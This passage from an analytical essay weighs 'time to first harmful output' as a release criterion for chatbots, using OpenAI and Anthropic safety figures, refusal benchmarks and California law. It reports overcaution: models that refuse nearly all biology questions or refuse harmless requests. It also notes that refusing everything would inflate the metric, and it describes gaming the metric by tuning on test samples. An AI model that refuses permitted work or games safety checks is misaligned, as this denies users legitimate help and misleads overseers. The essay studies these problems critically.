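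These figures measure potential rather than actual harm. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. It is also uncertain how accurately the grader identifies severe cases, which matter most. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a person's, but it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

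Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these failures.

### How often danger arises, and how often the model then fails

When only one kind of situation is risky, the sum given earlier for the rate of harmful replies in ordinary use has a single term:

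*r* = *s* × *f*,

where *s* is the share of turns in which the situation arises and *f* is the share of those in which the model fails.

Two products can have the same *r* but pose very different risks to a person in danger. Suppose one in 100,000 messages to a homework helper mentions suicide, and it answers all of those badly. Suppose also that half of all messages to a counseling chatbot mention suicide, and it answers one in 50,000 of those badly. Both products fail once per 100,000 turns, but a suicidal student would get a harmful reply from the homework helper the first time they mentioned suicide, and could use the counseling chatbot for years without getting one.

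In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of *s* for three kinds of sensitive conversation and the results of an update to GPT-5. The test scores come from sets of deliberately difficult conversations, with more than 1,000 in each set.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
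| Replies failing the difficult test, before and after the update | 73%, then 8% | 23%, then 9% | 50%, then 3% |
| Estimated reduction in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

These shares are small, but Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly audience at more than 800 million people, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

Here the difficult tests did predict the direction of change. Failures on them fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, compared with estimated reductions of 65%, 65% and 80% in real use. They predicted it better than the Challenging Prompts did, perhaps because OpenAI had worked specifically on these three problems and the improvements were large. But OpenAI gave only relative reductions for real use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 100 failures per 100,000 turns to 35, or from 1 to 0.35, and the time to a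 user's first failure would be 100 times as long in the second case.

Williams and colleagues later published *r* for the same three subjects, but dividing the published rates does not give a reliable *f*. For self-harm, GPT-5.4's rate of 0.0037% of turns divided by OpenAI's 0.05% of messages gives a failure rate of about 7%, which is plausible. For psychosis and similar conditions, 0.0052% divided by 0.01% gives 52%. For emotional reliance, 0.0321% divided by 0.03% gives 107%, which would mean more failures than risky messages.

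An answer above 100% shows that the figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's estimates of *s* date from October 2025 and the failure rates from March 2026, and the two may cover different parts of ChatGPT's traffic. The definitions also differ, because OpenAI's 0.01% counts possible emergencies involving psychosis or mania, while the failures include any reply that reinforces a paranoid belief. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result when events are this rare. The 7% for self-harm has the same weaknesses, even though it looks more believable.

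A developer could avoid the mismatch by grading one sample of traffic both for whether each message came from a risky situation and for whether the reply was harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) already has separate sections for challenging prompts and representative ones. Publishing *s* and *f* from the same representative sample would also show how long the people most at risk can use a product safely. If the 7% were correct, someone whose every message showed signs of suicidal thinking would send a median of about nine messages before the first harmful reply. If the risk were spread evenly over all users, the median would be 18,700 turns at the same overall rate.

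## Should release decisions depend on it?

The case for letting time to first harmful output decide whether a developer releases a model has five premises:

1. Much of the harm that people suffer from AI models comes in ordinary use.
2. Adversarial tests do not show how often this happens.
3. Developers can estimate the time to a first failure before release.
4. That time tells decision-makers something that an average rate does not.
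5. Making it a target would improve safety.

If all five premises are true, a developer should set a minimum time in advance and hold back any model that falls short of it. The evidence supports the premises about everyday harm and adversarial tests fairly well, but it supports the others only for a modified version of the measure.

### Everyday harm and a few capable attackers

People send chatbots so many messages that even rare failures add up. If GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 failures per 100,000 turns applied to all 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT handled each day in mid-2025, there would be about 92,500 failures a day. Nobody knows how many of those replies would lead to an injury, but some conversations have preceded deaths. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California named a chatbot law after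 Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

The most serious misuse, however, probably depends on a few capable attackers, and a developer may reasonably care more about them than about ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. The company's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious person abilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

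It is hard to say which danger is greater. If one in a million of the 92,500 daily failures led to a death, about 34 people would die each year. If an attack that killed 100,000 people had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. The failure count is not a guess, but the death rate per failure and the attack's likelihood and toll are, and changing any one of them by a factor of 10 could reverse the comparison.

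Time to first harmful output would give no warning if ten people among half a billion users learned how to get past every safeguard, because the survival curve for everyone else would stay the same. This is a decisive objection to a rule that approves any model whose ordinary users go long enough without a failure. It is not an objection to using the metric only to block a release when the time is too short. Under that rule, a model must still pass its adversarial tests, and the case for the rule requires only that everyday harm be serious enough to matter.

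### Whether adversarial tests are enough

The ratio between GPT-5.4's failure rates on hard prompts and in real use varied too much to calculate one rate from the other. A defender of conventional tests could reply that a release decision only requires knowing which model is safer, and that 11 models ranked almost identically in a stress test and in everyday chats.

But a developer usually has to compare a new model with its own predecessor, and the two may be close. When the rate of some type of disallowed content changed substantially between OpenAI's models, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of 13 cases. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in June 2026 that it was using these prompts for its launch decisions. It had also begun to use deployment simulation for those decisions and expected the simulation to play a larger role.

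### What a developer can estimate before release

Deployment simulation forecasts the rate of harmful outputs. To convert that rate into a time to first harmful output, a developer has to assume how risk varies between users and over each user's history. The third premise is therefore true of rates, but developers can measure the times only when people use the new model.

The forecasts are also occasionally far off. OpenAI acknowledges that these errors make them less trustworthy for release decisions, since a predicted jump in failures might be an artifact of the test.

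A strict limit would lead to wrong decisions because of this noise. Suppose forecasting errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with OpenAI's median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecast for a model whose true failure rate is half the limit would then exceed the limit about one time in eight. If the developer set separate limits for 11 types of content and the errors were independent, a model at half of every limit would have at least one forecast above its limit about three times in four. A developer should therefore respond to a forecast above the limit with more testing before cancelling a release.

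Changes in grading can also affect the result. Social media companies have had this problem when estimating prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work. A chatbot developer with a fixed limit could similarly fail a model because the grading process had changed.

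The best reply is to grade the old and new models together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, notes that earlier models' scores have changed since their own system cards were published because the tests are routinely updated, so comparing a new score with one published a year ago would be misleading. If a developer replays the same conversations with both models and uses the same graders, errors that affect both will partly cancel out.

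Even a shared grader needs a sensible standard. In one of Anthropic's test cases, the model refused to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic says many replies like this discouraged drug use, but its deliberately strict grading flagged them for their procedural detail. A measure that stops at the first flag would treat such a reply the same as one that supplied the dose.

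### How one first event can rank two systems wrongly

The fourth premise is true when risk varies between users, because an average rate can hide a small group who encounter their first failure very soon. But the time to the first failure of any kind doesn't measure how serious that failure is or how many more follow.

Two hypothetical chatbots each have a million users who take 10 turns a day. Chatbot A often makes mildly insulting remarks but almost never gives advice that could kill someone. Chatbot B is usually polite but gives such advice much more often. Every user of a given chatbot faces the same risk.

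| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failures per 100,000 turns | 200 | 5 |
| Grave failures per 100,000 turns | 0.1 | 5 |
| Median time to the first failure of any kind | about 5 weeks | about 2 years |
| Median time to the first grave failure | about 190 years | about 4 years |
| Grave failures among all users in 30 days | 300 | 15,000 |

B looks 20 times as safe as A when measured by time to any failure, but it produces 50 times as many grave failures. A developer who had to meet a one-year minimum on this metric would release B and hold back A.

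A weighted score could correct the ranking. If one grave failure counts as much as *w* mild ones, A scores 200 + 0.1*w* and B scores 5 + 5*w*. B is worse whenever *w* is more than about 40, and most people would probably weight potentially fatal advice far more heavily than that. But people will disagree about the weight, and a combined score hides that disagreement. It also lets a developer offset an increase in grave failures by making the chatbot more polite.

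Reporting each severity class separately avoids this, as long as the developer keeps tracking grave failures after a mild one. If the developer stopped observing A's users at the first insult, most of their later turns would be missing from the data on grave failures. The developer can also report the average number of failures per user, which distinguishes one bad reply from a month of bad replies.

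Rare failures remain a problem even with separate classes. A large replay would find B's grave failures, which occur once in 20,000 turns. A's occur once in a million turns, which is too rare for OpenAI's method to measure, since its limit is roughly one in 200,000 messages. An evaluator would need about three million turns without a grave failure to show with 95% confidence that a rate is no higher than A's. For failures that are rarer or worse, the developer has to rely on adversarial tests and on limiting what the system can do.

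### The chatbot that refuses everything

A chatbot that refuses every request will do very well on this measure unless the measure also counts harmful omissions, such as failing to tell someone with a stroke to call an ambulance. If developers had to lengthen the time to first harmful output, the easiest way would often be to make the chatbot refuse more requests.

Current models differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein research, five times each. One model refused 0.1% of the time and another 94.6%. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a more tightly controlled microbe or toxin.

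With this design, the researchers could check whether a model refuses risky requests more often than benign ones. They scored each model by subtracting the share of benign requests it refused from the share of the riskiest requests it refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than earlier versions' scores, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. However, those requests also described legitimate research, so refusing them was not necessarily right. In a separate set of 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, three models refused only about 1% of the time.

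Claude Fable 5 shows how wrongful refusals can make a model less useful. When its filters blocked a request, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic said early on that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. If exactly 5% of sessions had a switch, at random, half of all users would see one by their 14th session. A biologist would see one much sooner, since *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology filter, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. The company expected this to help people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

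The obvious repair is to report wrongful refusals beside harmful outputs. Anthropic already does this on its own test sets, and the results for Fable 5.1 show a trade-off:

| | Without added instructions | With the instructions used on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless but sensitive requests that it refused | 0% | 0.34% |

Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how common each type of request is. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and one in 100 is harmless but sensitive, the instructions would prevent about five harmful replies per 100,000 requests and cause three or four wrongful refusals. That seems worthwhile if the harmful replies are dangerous. If harmless but sensitive requests were 100 times as common as harmful ones instead of 10 times, there would be about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful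 reply prevented. These figures don't predict results on claude.ai, because the test prompts are not a sample of real use.

### Tuning to the sampled conversations

A developer could also lengthen the measured time by training a model on the conversations in the test. Suppose graders find 10 failures in 100,000 replayed turns, each of a different kind. The developer trains the model until it handles all 10 correctly, and the measured rate on the same test falls to zero. But failures of kinds that the sample missed occur about 10 times per 100,000 turns by the Good–Turing estimate, so the real rate has hardly changed.

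If all 10 failures had been of one kind, fixing it properly would have removed most of the failures in real use too. Training a model to do better on common requests is the response hoped for in the fifth premise, and Cobb and Mills found that a similar approach worked well for software. The danger comes from training on a sample and then using the same sample to judge the result.

Developers can improve a model with one set of conversations and test it on another that the training team has never seen. Ideally, an outside evaluator would choose the second set after training ends. Developers can also compare the predicted failure rate with real use after release, because a model that has only learned the sample will fail more often than predicted.

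A developer could also meet the target in ways that don't involve the sample. If the limit applies to the first 300 turns, the developer could make the chatbot unusually cautious with new users and relax the safeguards later. It could also exclude failures by classifying the users involved as attackers. Publishing the rules for classifying users and measuring over more than one time horizon would make both practices easier to detect, though an outsider would still need access to the data to be sure.

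### Simpler measures

Several alternatives need less information than a survival curve. A rate per 100,000 turns is the easiest to estimate before release. It includes repeated failures, but it doesn't show whether they affect many people or a few. The share of users affected in a month does, but it rises when people use the product more, even if the model is no worse.

For new users, the share affected in their first month is one minus the value of the survival curve at one month. This alternative is therefore a version of time to first harmful output, and many people would find it easier to understand. "One user in 90 received a dangerous reply this month" is clearer than a median of five years, which readers could take to mean that they are safe until the fifth year.

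YouTube publishes a prevalence figure called the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the estimated share of video views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, not counting spam. The company samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, so a violating video counts in proportion to how often people watch it. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. If every view carried the same risk at the later rate, the median viewer would reach a first violating video after about 800 views.

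Like any average rate, the figure gives most weight to heavy users and hides uneven risk. It also depends on what the company's rules prohibit. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase in early 2025 after the company tightened its policy on online gambling. When YouTube introduced the measure, the NZ Herald pointed out that it relied on the company's own judgments, without an independent audit. If reviewers classified fewer videos as violations, the rate could fall even if people watched the same videos.

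Even so, publishing the figure regularly, with the same definition and a stated range, is more useful than an occasional headline figure of two minutes or ten years. Meta also reports that wrongful removals make up less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Measuring mistakes against all content may make its record look better than it is. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million mistakes, and a platform that removed very little could score well even if most of its removals were wrong. A chatbot developer should instead report the share of harmless sensitive requests that the model refuses.

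| Measure | Requires following each user? | Counts repeated failures? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 turns | No | Yes | Hides who bears the risk |
| Share of users affected in a month | Yes | No | Changes with the amount of use |
| Violative view rate | No | Yes | Gives heavy users the most weight |
| Share with no failure after 300 turns | Yes | No | Mixes high-risk and low-risk users unless reported by group |

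### What laws and companies require

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models. According to CSET, developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk in advance and should release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. They decide what is acceptable, but they can't move the threshold when a release date approaches. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says they must also send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market and report serious incidents within set periods.

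A release rule based on everyday failures would need the same kind of threshold. But the code bases its risk levels on a model's capabilities, which do not show how often the model gives a lonely teenager bad advice. Monitoring after release may uncover such failures, but the code sets no limit on how often they may occur.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deaths that each followed a separate conversation would not be counted together toward that threshold.

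California's laws on companion chatbots apply much more directly to ordinary use. The first, SB 243, became law in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that it requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content from users. The protocol describes what should happen when someone mentions suicide, but not how often the chatbot fails to follow it.

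Adam's Law, or SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, goes further. GovBuddy's bill tracker entry, *SB 1119*, describes a yearly assessment of risks to children that must consider the likelihood of harm. Brinsa's *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026) adds that operators will also have to assess risks before they release new products. An operator could use a survival curve for minors to estimate the likelihood of harm, although neither summary suggests that the law requires one. The law also requires an independent audit, but the reports are confidential, so parents might not see the result.

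Two other provisions would affect the measurement. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Operators that determine age could report failures separately for minors. The law also limits how long minors can use a chatbot, which would reduce the number of failures without any change to the model, especially if failures become more likely late in a conversation.

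Companies' own rules, like the laws, focus on catastrophe. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests its models against thresholds for catastrophic risks. It reports everyday safety in a different part of the system card, and worse results there don't necessarily stop a release. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 despite some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. The company said that new instructions for the model on claude.ai had largely dealt with the problem, and that it was working on a fix in training. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, but a published limit on such failures would have let outsiders check whether the product met it with the new instructions. OpenAI publishes forecasts of everyday failures, but its account of deployment simulation doesn't give a failure rate at which the company would hold back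 a model.

### A form that answers most of the objections

The version that best withstands these objections has two stages. Before release, the developer replays fresh conversations with the old and new models and estimates failure rates per 100,000 turns. It reports each severity class separately, along with wrongful refusals from the same conversations. Reviewers check the flags, because false alarms can otherwise far outnumber the real failures.

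Sampling error need not be a serious obstacle at this stage. Suppose the old model produces 37 self-harm failures in a million turns and the new one produces 60. If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the developer should investigate before going further. With 100,000 turns, the counts might be 4 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

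In the second stage, the developer releases the model to a limited group and measures the time to first harmful output directly. If 10,000 consenting users take 10 turns a day for 30 days, and the model has GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm failures, graders will find about 111 failures in three million turns. Counting how many users encountered those failures, and how soon, would show whether the risk falls mainly on a small group that needs its own safeguards.

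The developer should widen a limited release only if the share of users who have had a failure after, say, 30 and 300 turns is within the limits set for each severity class and for groups such as minors. A limited release puts its participants at some risk, but it exposes far fewer people than a general release would. The developer should watch for grave failures from the first day and stop early if they are more common than expected.

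The developer also has to set the limits before seeing the results, and statistical methods can't determine what they should be. Even a limit of one grave self-harm failure per 10,000 users in their first 300 turns would allow 50,000 people to receive one among half a billion users.
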